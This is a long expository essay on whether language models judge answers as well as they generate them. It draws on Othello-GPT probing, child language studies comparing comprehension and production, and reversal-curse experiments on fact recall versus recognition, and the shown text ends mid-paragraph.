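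DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted its own examples but misclassified nearly as many of the researchers' examples as GPT-4o did. Perhaps it applied some concepts consistently but wrongly, or its own examples were easier to judge. Some of the researchers' labels may also be debatable.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the material used for the psychology questions. The researchers took 40 responses from a Reddit forum about whether people are overreacting, and behavioral scientists hired online labeled them. The post also objects that the researchers never prove that any keystone is enough to show understanding. The researchers had partly anticipated this objection. When they required several correct classifications as well as a definition, models did only modestly better on further questions.

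The comparison with people is a bigger weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues list mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't measure how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to spot it in a Reddit post. Without that number, the study shows that these models applied concepts unreliably, but not that they did so in ways people never do.

### What a model can learn from game moves

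*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that skeptics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction. Training a network to predict text could likewise produce one that carries out the steps of a calculation. The analogy is a good reason not to infer how a model works from its training objective alone, but we have to look inside a particular model to learn how it works.

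Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. They trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

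A low error rate like this is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

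Li and colleagues therefore looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT by training a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with more than 25% for probes on an untrained model. They then altered the internal activity until the probe predicted a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves now fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had made no difference. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

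*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe as flexible as theirs might have computed the board itself. Other work mostly answers this objection. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler linear probe works well if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result and found that the probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between a baseline that ignores flipped discs and perfect accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

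The follow-up most relevant to judging is Cao, Hindupur and Ba's *From States to Dynamics* (2026). They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's internal activity to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. On new games, the probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Othello-GPT had trained only on legal games, never on judging moves, but its internal activity contained much of the information needed to judge whether a move was legal.

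Extracting that information required labeled examples. A method without labels, based on how far the internal activity shifts from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one only about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues also inserted the illegal moves themselves instead of using the model's own mistakes. When Othello-GPT plays whole games on its own, about one in nine contains an illegal move, and those moves may be harder to detect because the model gave them a high enough probability to play them.

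### How far the game results carry over

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) defines this as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By this definition, the claim is well supported, and it refutes the idea that predicting sequences can teach only surface patterns. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the evidence supports a learned representation that helps with prediction, but not an ability to discover new rules.

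Othello-GPT was trained on random legal play, in which every legal move is equally likely, so predicting moves well is almost the same task as telling legal moves from illegal ones. Predicting ordinary text is less like judging it, because a likely continuation can be a common mistake. Bender and Koller could add that the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas the cable messages in their octopus thought experiment don't determine what a coconut is.

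The result also depends on the training games. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, but a model trained on championship games scored 0.00. When they replaced a tenth of each model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, 97% of the first model's games stayed legal, compared with only 5% of the second's. Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games, since people write it for a purpose and leave most possibilities unexplored.

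Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots a judging task, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. The researchers then paired different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could still be true under each set. GPT-4's verdicts matched across the two sets in only 21% of cases, and the best of eight models reached 53%. The test is strict, because one mismatch among five statements counts as a failure. Still, we would expect this kind of inconsistency if the verdicts depended on how the clues were worded. These models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer ones have the same problem.

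### New proofs

New mathematics is much harder to explain as copied phrasing. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a core algorithm that a Claude model found without human input. A running time of 2^o(n), where n measures the size of the problem, eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any constant c above zero.

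Many earlier results had assumed the hypothesis was true, so the training text would, if anything, have favored it. A proof checker also accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, regardless of style.

A skeptic could answer that the checker did the judging, and that a system can get a proof accepted if it makes enough attempts. But combining familiar phrases would almost never produce a valid proof of a new theorem, so the attempts must already have been good. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the model does more than imitate surface patterns when it produces answers. It is weaker evidence about judging, since it doesn't show how often the same model would find the flaw in someone else's proof.

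It also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's original argument, which is limited to systems trained only to predict text. They exempt systems trained on tasks whose data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also accept that a learner that can interpret the tests included with computer code would have partial access to what the code does. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards plausibly provides something similar, because a program checks the model's answers. So even if the octopus argument is sound, we can conclude little from it about current models.

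### Where the predictions differ

The surface-pattern view and the training-objective account both predict that current models judge answers worse than people who produce equally good ones. They differ on how much training would help. If models only lack practice, as the training-objective account holds, then practice should improve their judging even on material unlike the training examples. The surface-pattern view predicts that practice would only give them more patterns to imitate. A model trained to mark arithmetic would get better at marking familiar problems, then become unreliable again when the type of problem changed.

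The density-model argument, on which a good generator already contains an evaluator, makes a third prediction:

| Account | Judging now | After training on judgments | On unfamiliar material after that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface patterns | Weak, because nothing in the model tracks correctness | Better on examples like those in training | Still unreliable |
| Training objective | Weak, for lack of practice | Better | Also better |
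| Density model | Good where the model writes well, if we can extract the verdict | Mostly easier to extract | Good where the model also writes well |

The first row describes a stricter view than the one Bender and Koller defend. They discuss training data in which people label how two texts are related, such as whether one follows from the other. They allow that a system trained on this data may have learned to spot the relation without understanding the texts, or that the labels provide a signal beyond pure form. Judgments of answers are the same kind of label, so their argument doesn't settle what training on those judgments would do.

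To separate the first two rows, researchers would need to train a model to judge one kind of material and test it on another where the cues from training mislead, as Niven and Kao did with negated sentences. Skeptics would also need to define "surface pattern" beforehand. If the term covers whatever lets a model track an Othello board or find a new algorithm, their view no longer gives a reason to expect unreliable judging.

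## Whether people really understand before they produce

The training-objective account relies on a contrast between people and models. *The Generative AI Paradox* claims that people need a basic understanding of a subject before they can produce expert-level work on it, while models can produce such work without that understanding. The paper cites three works on expertise to support its claim about people. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question in children, who learn to understand and produce speech within the same few years.

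### Understanding words and saying them

Most children say their first words around their first birthday. *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) reports a test of whether infants understand any words before then. Each of the 33 infants sat on a parent's lap facing two pictures, such as a banana and some hair, while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. The parent then named one of the pictures in a short sentence. The words all named foods or body parts, and nobody had taught them to the infants in the laboratory.

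Because infants may like one picture more than the other, Bergelson and Swingley compared how much each infant looked at the banana after hearing "banana" with how much the same infant looked at it after hearing "hair". Naming a picture raised its share of looking by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the share rose for 26 of the 33 infants. The parents also filled in a checklist of 395 words, and the most common answer was that their child knew none of them.

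The effect is small, and other researchers haven't always found it. In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) tested 42 infants from German-speaking homes, aged 6 to 14 months. Overall, the infants looked no more at the named picture than at the other one. They heard an unfamiliar man instead of a parent, which may have made the task harder. They did better when one of the two words was much more common in their lives than the other. An infant could succeed on such pairs without knowing what either word means, by looking at the more familiar object on hearing the more familiar word. Steil and colleagues report that a reanalysis of Bergelson and Swingley's youngest infants found a similar pattern. So six-month-olds probably connect some words with objects, but the connection may be too weak to count as knowing what the words mean.

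Children understand more words than they say, and this is much clearer in the second year. In vocabulary counts from the 1970s, children began to understand words at about 9 months and understood 50 at 13 months. They began to say words at about 12 months and said 50 at 18 months. Later surveys of parents put the first understood words at about 8 months. *Interrogating Early Word Knowledge* (Weaver and Saffran, 2025) examines how well such reports agree with experiments. In several of the studies that Steil and colleagues review, the agreement was weak, partly because parents differ on what counts as understanding a word.

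This delay is limited to early childhood. Bergelson (2020) points out in *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* that kindergarteners who see a new creature called a blicket can immediately reply, "I like blickets!" Part of the delay may therefore come from difficulty controlling the mouth and tongue rather than a difference in what the child knows. In 1962 Eric Lenneberg described an extreme case, a boy who was physically unable to speak but understood complex grammar. A language model has no comparable obstacle to producing a word, so we shouldn't expect it to show this part of the delay.

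### An experiment on grammar

In 1963 Fraser, Bellugi and Brown published a classic comparison of understanding and speaking in three-year-olds. Whitehurst and Vasta (1975), in *Is Language Acquired Through Imitation?*, describe how it worked. Each item was a pair of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, such as "The girl shows the dog the cat" and "The girl shows the cat the dog", with a picture for each. The children did three tasks:

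- In the imitation task, they repeated each sentence after the experimenter.
- In the comprehension task, they pointed to the picture that matched each sentence.
- In the production task, they heard both sentences without learning which picture went with which, then described each picture.

On all ten grammatical features, the children scored highest at imitation and lowest at production. Lovell and Dixon later found the same order in children aged two to six.

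Comprehension's lead over production depended on the scoring. Fernald (1972), in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that the scoring method had inflated the number of production errors. When Fernald repeated the study, comprehension came out ahead under the old scoring, but there was no significant difference once the scoring was corrected. A child is also more likely to point to the right picture by luck than to describe it correctly by luck, and the same problem arises when we compare a model's verdicts with its solutions.

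Fernald's correction doesn't explain why the children repeated sentences better than they understood them. To some extent, three-year-olds can produce correct sentences without grasping the grammar. But they don't simply copy what they hear. Whitehurst and Vasta quote an exchange in which an adult asked a child to repeat "John who cried came to my party" and the child answered, "John cried and he came to my party." The child kept the meaning but changed the grammar, which requires having understood the sentence.

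### Children who speak better than they understand

Children sometimes use word order correctly before they can reliably interpret it. In English and Dutch, word order usually shows who is doing what to whom. In 1975 Chapman and Miller asked English-speaking children between 20 and 32 months old to act out sentences with toys. For sentences like "The boat is pulling the girl", the children made the boat do the pulling only about half the time. When the same children described such events, they used the correct word order more than 80% of the time.

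Critics objected that acting out a sentence is demanding for a two-year-old, so a child may understand the sentence and still fail the task. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020) therefore used an easier task with Dutch speakers in *Production before comprehension in the emergence of transitive constructions*. The participants heard a sentence such as "The car is pushing the cow" and chose between two animated pictures, one of the car pushing the cow and one of the cow pushing the car. In a separate task, they described pictures of the same kind.

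| | Chose the right picture | Used the right word order when speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 54% | 81% |
| Three-year-olds | 70% | 92% |
| Adults | 97% | 100% |

The two-year-olds were close to guessing when they chose pictures. The 81% is a rough figure because only five of them said enough for the researchers to analyze their speech, but the 92% for the older group comes from 16 children. In another version of the task, the children only had to watch while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. On average, they looked at the right picture no more than about 60% of the time, which counts against the idea that they understood the sentences but had trouble responding.

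Critics also suspect that speaking tasks make children look better than they are, because children may repeat phrases they have memorized. In this experiment, the children heard sentences with the same verb and structure just before they described the pictures. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since a memorized frame like "the … is pushing the …" doesn't tell a child which noun goes first. But the eye tracker showed that the children looked first at whichever thing was doing the pushing or pulling, so some of them may have got the order right by naming things in the order they looked at them.

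Hendriks and her collaborators have a different explanation, which locates the asymmetry in the child's grammar. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers start from the difference between the speaker's task and the hearer's. A speaker has a meaning and needs the best form for it, while a hearer has a form and needs the best meaning. They use Optimality Theory, which treats a grammar as a ranking of preferences that can conflict. One preference is for the subject to come before the object. Another is for the subject to be more animate than the object. Adult speakers of Dutch rank word order higher. Suppose that a child ranks animacy higher:

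1. The child hears "The car is pushing the cow". If the car is pushing, the meaning fits the word order but violates the animacy preference. If the cow is pushing, it is the other way around. The child picks the cow.
2. The child sees a car pushing a cow and has to describe it. The car is the one pushing whatever the child says, so the animacy preference can't favor one sentence over another. Word order decides, and the child says the right thing.

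The same grammar therefore produces correct speech and incorrect understanding. The results partly fit this account. Three-year-olds chose the right picture 79% of the time when an animal acted on a vehicle, but only 54% when a vehicle acted on an animal. Even adults took about 2.3 seconds to choose when the subject was a vehicle and 2.0 seconds when it was an animal. But a child who strictly ranked animacy first would be wrong nearly every time a vehicle acted on an animal, and the children were wrong only about half the time. The account also predicts that animacy won't affect speech, yet the children used the right order more often when the subject was an animal.

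Pronouns are a second, longer-lasting exception. Dutch children as old as six often guess whether "him" in "The penguin is hitting him with a pan" refers to the penguin or to someone else. They interpret "himself" correctly, and they use "him" correctly in their own speech well before they interpret it correctly. *Asymmetries between production and comprehension and the development of Theory of Mind* (Hendriks, 2011) links this gap to the ability to reason about what other people think. To rule out the penguin hitting itself, a listener has to realize that a speaker who meant that would have said "himself", whereas the speaker only has to choose the right word.

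Children understand some word order by seventeen months, so these exceptions don't mean that they learn to use it before they have any understanding of it. At that age, they look at the matching video when they hear "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" Both characters are animate, so only word order shows who is washing whom. Later, children misunderstand sentences in which another cue suggests the wrong meaning. A child's correct speech is a poor guide to whether the child will understand those sentences, much as a model's correct definition of a concept is a poor guide to how it will classify examples.

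Clark and Hecht argued in 1983 that comprehension and production are separate processes, which a child has to learn to coordinate. On this view, either can develop ahead of the other, so researchers have to test both. In *Production Practice During Language Learning Improves Comprehension*, researchers taught people an artificial language, with some practicing production and others comprehension. Practicing production improved people's comprehension. This suggests that even if the processes are separate, practice at production doesn't train production alone, at least in people. But in children, according to *A developmental perspective on the integration of language production and comprehension* (2013), such links appear only in particular skills and at particular ages.

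### Recognizing, recalling and finding fault

An infant who looks at a banana on hearing "banana" has recognized the word with the answer in view, while a child who says "banana" has to recall it. People generally find recognition easier, and Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in language models learning new facts. The fact that children understand words before they can say them therefore doesn't distinguish people from models.

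Neither ability is the same as judging whether something is right. A child can understand "The doggy goed home" without noticing the mistake. Good comprehension can hide mistakes, because a listener who has worked out the meaning may never notice the exact words. An experimenter could test children's judgment by having a puppet say sentences and asking the children which ones it got wrong, but none of the experiments above did this.

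Adults can be poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. In this case, producing an explanation first made people judge their understanding more accurately.

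Adults also miss flaws in other people's arguments, even in grade-school mathematics, as Sun and colleagues found.

### The human baseline that nobody measured

West and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions about texts the models had written. For comparison, they assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly. They did not collect any texts from people, which they describe as a complex process. They also expected experts to do even better.

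The assumption is plausible for simple questions. Someone who has just written a story about three friends building a house will know how many friends there were. The assumption is less plausible when the text is long, when the writer returns to it weeks later, or when the question is whether the text contains a mistake. A writer who left out a step in an argument still knows the step and may mentally fill it in while rereading.

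Part of the result doesn't depend on the assumption, because human readers also answered questions about the models' texts better than the models did. But we don't know how well people answer questions about their own texts. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions about its texts correctly and people answer 90% of them correctly. The model's deficit relative to human authors would be 18 points if people scored 98% on their own writing, but only 4 if they overlooked things and scored 84%. Researchers could measure this by having people and models write from the same prompts and then asking each of them about both sets of texts.

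The child studies don't supply the missing evidence either, because the claim about people concerns expert-level work, not a toddler's first 50 words. The evidence therefore supports the reversed profile only in a narrow form. It is wrong as a general rule about which ability comes first, because models also recognize before they recall, and children sometimes say things correctly that they misinterpret. But there is decent evidence that 2023 models answered questions about texts less accurately than people whose writing was no better than the models'. Sun and colleagues' more recent comparison found the same pattern in spotting flaws in reasoning for most models, but not for the best one.

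### How children's learning differs

If people judge better than models that write equally well, the way they learn may be part of the reason. Children listen for months before they speak, and they hear words while looking at and handling things. Listening more is only part of what helps them. Bergelson recorded 44 infants at home each month from age 6 to 17 months and found that the number and variety of nouns they heard hardly changed. Yet infants become much better at understanding words at around 12 to 14 months. Bergelson concludes that they get better at learning from the same input, perhaps because they can share attention with an adult or remember more. Starting to talk may also help, by making them realize what words are for.

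Next-token prediction has no separate period of listening, because training scores the model's predictions from the first token on. Cannizzaro and Hendriks criticize a computer simulation of child language for treating comprehension as predicting the next word, which they doubt is how children comprehend. Prediction is probably part of how children comprehend, though. Bergelson suggests that an older infant who hears "Where's the" already expects a noun, while a younger one may hear only "bla bla banana".

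Children also get feedback on what they say. When a child says "The doggy goed home", a parent may answer, "No, son, the doggy went home." In recordings of three children aged 28 to 35 months, parents repeated almost 30% of the children's utterances in fuller or corrected form. This is one reason to doubt Gold's assumption that children learn without corrections. But it isn't clear that the corrections teach much grammar. In an experiment that Whitehurst and Vasta describe, children who heard an adult expand their every remark in this way improved less than children who simply got relevant replies.

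The consequences of speaking are another source of feedback. A child who asks for juice and gets milk can tell that something went wrong, even if nobody comments on the sentence. Next-token prediction gives the model no feedback of this kind, because the next piece of text is the same whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference, since it rewards or penalizes text that the model itself wrote.

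Lenneberg's case suggests that feedback on one's own speech isn't essential for understanding. The boy could not speak, so nobody could correct or misunderstand his sentences, yet he still learned to follow complex grammar. But he could see what was happening when people spoke to him and find out whether he had understood them, which a model trained only on text can't do.

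## Whether facts learned for saying can be used for judging

A language model judging the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia has to use a fact that it learned by predicting sentences. People can usually use a fact in whatever way a question requires. Someone who has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who Tereshkova was, name the first woman in space, or reject a claim that it was someone else. Training a language model on a fact sometimes produces only one of these abilities.

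### The reversal curse

The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated it with invented celebrities, so that the model could not have met the facts before. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. Other facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences work in either direction. The researchers then asked for the descriptions and the names:

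| Training sentences | Correct when the question follows the training order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given the description of a celebrity from the name-first set, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models and a much larger dataset didn't help.

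The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so they could follow the logic. Their failure was in reversing facts stored in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though at least one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order.

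More text won't necessarily solve the problem, because a fact stated only once is stated in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the web probably states common facts in both orders but mentions many others rarely or only once.

### Why the loss teaches one direction

The next-token loss shows where the curse comes from. If we treat the name and the description as single tokens, the loss on the sentence about Daphne Barrington is

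loss = −log p(name) − log p(is | name) − log p(description | name is)

The first term trains the model to predict the name at the start of a sentence, before the description appears. The last term trains it to predict the description from the name. Answering the reverse question requires p(name | description), which isn't in the formula.

A perfect density model would still do better than this. Berglund and colleagues observe that people often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a text that says "A is B" makes it more likely that another text says "B is A". A model that had fully learned the patterns of its corpus would raise the probability of the second sentence after training on the first. The reversal curse is therefore evidence that real models fall well short of the ideal that the density-model argument relies on.

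Theorists have worked out how the failure arises in very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. We can picture such a model as a table of numbers, with a column for each word in the prompt and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the number in Alice's column and Bob's row. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a different entry, the number in Bob's column and Alice's row. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, as a model of this kind trains, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

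*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result, in which Alice is tied with every other candidate for Bob's wife. It also proves that adding seemingly useless sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data breaks the tie.

Their explanation is that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, tends toward the smallest table that fits the training data. They measure size by the nuclear norm, which is lower when the rows of a table resemble one another. A stripped-down example with one couple shows the effect. Suppose that every entry the training sentences raise is 1, and that the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row could be either 0 or 1:

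| Training sentences | Size of the table if the entry is 0 | Size if the entry is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice's husband is Bob" | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | 2.24 | 2 |

With only the first sentence, the smallest table leaves the entry at 0. With the other two, it sets the entry to 1, because that makes both rows identical. The model therefore learns an association that no sentence stated.

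Ma and colleagues tried this on a pretrained model with a billion parameters, and its success rate on reversed real-world relations rose from nearly zero to about 50%. Their proof makes the idealized assumption that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". But the experiment still used ordinary next-token prediction, so that objective doesn't make the reversal curse inevitable, and a small change to the text can weaken it.

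### Training in both directions

Masked training can also weaken the curse. Developers hide some of the words in a text and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared this with next-token prediction on several sets of invented facts. The models saw many of the facts in both orders during training, which should have taught them that the relations were reversible. The test used facts they had seen in only one order.

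One masked method used BERT, a model built to fill in blanks. The other adapted a next-token model by training it to write out the complete sentence when given a version with a blank.

| Facts | Next-token prediction | BERT-style masked training | Masked training of a next-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of symbols | About 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | About 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
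| Fictional celebrities | About 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

We can't tell from the last two rows which masked method is better, because the researchers applied them to different models with different pretraining.

In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues still hid words but never hid A, the item that the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. The models therefore needed practice predicting A, even when they saw A and B together and had access to the words on both sides. The identity sentences suggest that this practice can be quite indirect, since "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the model predict Alice but doesn't mention Bob.

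Masked training might work by giving the model a single representation of each fact that it can use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of this in the models' internal activity, where the pattern for a fact stayed far from the pattern for its reverse. They also trained a simple classifier to tell whether two patterns came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. For the adapted next-token model, the classifier could not distinguish reversed pairs from unrelated ones. For BERT, it mostly confused reversed pairs with pairs of facts about the same subject. The models seem to store the two directions separately, although the test would miss a more complicated connection between them.

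Jeon and colleagues explain how masked training can fill in the second entry. They study masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order. Training on "___ is B" teaches such a model to find A when B is on the right of the blank, but the reverse question "B is ___" puts B on the left. In their one-layer model, B contributes to the score for A by the amount

attention to B × stored evidence for A given B

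Only the attention depends on where B is. The stored evidence is the same in both sentences, so training on one can improve the answer to the other. But evidence for A given B is separate from evidence for B given A, so this theory is compatible with two entries per fact. Two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, showed the signs the theory predicts.

Golovneva and colleagues kept next-token prediction and also trained on the text backward, leaving names intact, so "Cruise was born … to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" became "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to … born was Cruise". On invented biographies, a model's accuracy at giving a person's full name from six details rose from 0% to 99%, but it stayed at 0% when the only detail was a birth date. The gains were much smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on real text. With one guess, its accuracy at naming a celebrity from a parent's name rose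 from 0.9% to 3.6%.

These results favor the training-objective account, at least for producing answers, because the models mostly learned to produce what they were trained to predict. But none of these experiments tested how well the models judge answers.

### Recognizing a name without being able to recall it

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, added a test of judgment. They trained six open models on the facts that Berglund and colleagues had invented, then asked for each fact in two ways. An open question gave the description and asked for the name, while a multiple-choice question gave the description and four names. LLaMA3-8B, a model from Meta, had these scores for identifying the person:

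| Training sentences | Open question | Choice of four names |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The open scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply. Guessing would get 25% of the choices right.

For facts learned with the name first, the reversal curse almost disappeared when the model could choose the answer from a list of four names. One possible reason is that the model can start from each name on the list. If it has learned to continue from "Daphne Barrington" to her film, it can compare that film with the one in the question, then do the same for the other three names. A generative classifier works similarly, scoring each label by how well it predicts the input. The result therefore supports the view that a generator contains a usable evaluator. It also shows that a model's failure to produce an answer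 is weak evidence that it would fail to recognize that answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A "direct" question asks for the item that comes later in the passage, and a "reverse" question asks for the earlier one.

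Calderon and colleagues also tested whether each model could supply a fact when given the passage that leads up to it, to separate forgotten facts from ones the model never learned. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it could supply this way. When it reasoned before answering open questions, the gap between directions shrank from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did worse in the reverse direction, and nine did better.

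Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure to recall facts that the models have stored. Their experiment is less controlled than the ones with invented celebrities, because other web pages may state the same facts in the opposite order. But it suggests that the curse is now fairly mild for facts on Wikipedia and affects producing answers more than judging them.

### Recalling a name without being able to recognize it

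On the description-first facts, LLaMA3-8B could usually name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when given no options, but it did little better than guessing when it had to pick the right name from four. The other five models did the same, scoring between 84.6% and 94.2% on open questions and between 22.3% and 28.8% on multiple-choice questions. This is a clear evaluation deficit, since the models failed to recognize answers they could produce.

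Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from a name when recalling a fact. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name. On these questions, the fact began with a name between 70% and 89% of the time. Starting from a name works for the name-first facts. For the others, the models had learned to go from the description to the name, so starting from a name didn't retrieve the fact and they made something up. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose Pendleton, although the sentence it was trained on named Uriah Hawthorne.

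The researchers call this habit a "thinking bias" and tried to remove it through training. They extended training from 3 passes through the data to 20, but the models still scored close to chance. They also added more invented people to the training data, along with multiple-choice questions about them and the correct answers. The models got better at questions about those people but stayed near chance on questions about the original people.

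This last result is hard to explain on the training-objective account. If the models lacked only practice at choosing, practice on one group of people should have helped with another group whose facts they had learned in the same form. Instead, they improved only on the material in the practice questions, as the surface-pattern view predicts. But these models were small, and they had learned the facts from brief extra training. The failure also seems to depend on the format of the question, so a user could probably avoid it by asking the open question first and comparing the reply with the options.

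### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

By contrast, in an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, eight open models learned to recognize invented facts before they could reliably produce them. One of these facts was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. To verify it, a model had to accept Hoibalbali as the cure and reject a wrong candidate.

The result is more convincing because the researchers asked each verification question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a habit of saying yes wouldn't raise the score. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models had learned to accept any claim that used the new word. The scores on these control questions barely changed during training.

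At some points in training, the models verified facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. This gap can't be explained by one task being easier to guess than the other. With enough training, production caught up in most of the models, but one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap at the end. The training loss can fall steadily throughout, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice the gap.

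Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences stating unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off much higher, particularly in the larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the facts. Verification had also needed less training than production.

This is the opposite of an evaluation deficit, and it fits the density-model account better than the training-objective account. A model may have made "Hoibalbali" somewhat more probable after the name of the disease, but not yet the most probable continuation. It could then use that increase in probability to recognize the answer before it can write it.

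But a model could also answer these questions by recognizing that two names belong together, without judging whether the statement is true. That would explain why the models kept accepting the old answers after the researchers replaced them, since the old pairs had appeared together many times. This familiarity is enough to reject an answer that has never appeared with the subject of the question, but not one that used to be true or is a popular misconception.

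### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in leading models, using OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. They chose three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which many publications report; scores of individual NBA basketball games, which fewer report; and old lottery numbers, which hardly any keep discussing. The models had to produce each figure, accept the true one, and reject one the researchers had altered, for example by changing a basketball score by 1 to 10 points.

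The models could neither produce nor verify figures from the least-covered records. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify many figures they couldn't produce, and with the most coverage they could do both. We would expect this order from the experiment with invented facts.

The averages are less impressive than they look. Suppose a model recognized exactly those facts that it could produce, and flipped a coin for the rest. GPT 5.4, which produced 45% of the figures, would then verify 45% + 55% / 2 = 72.5% correctly. The last column makes the same calculation for each model:

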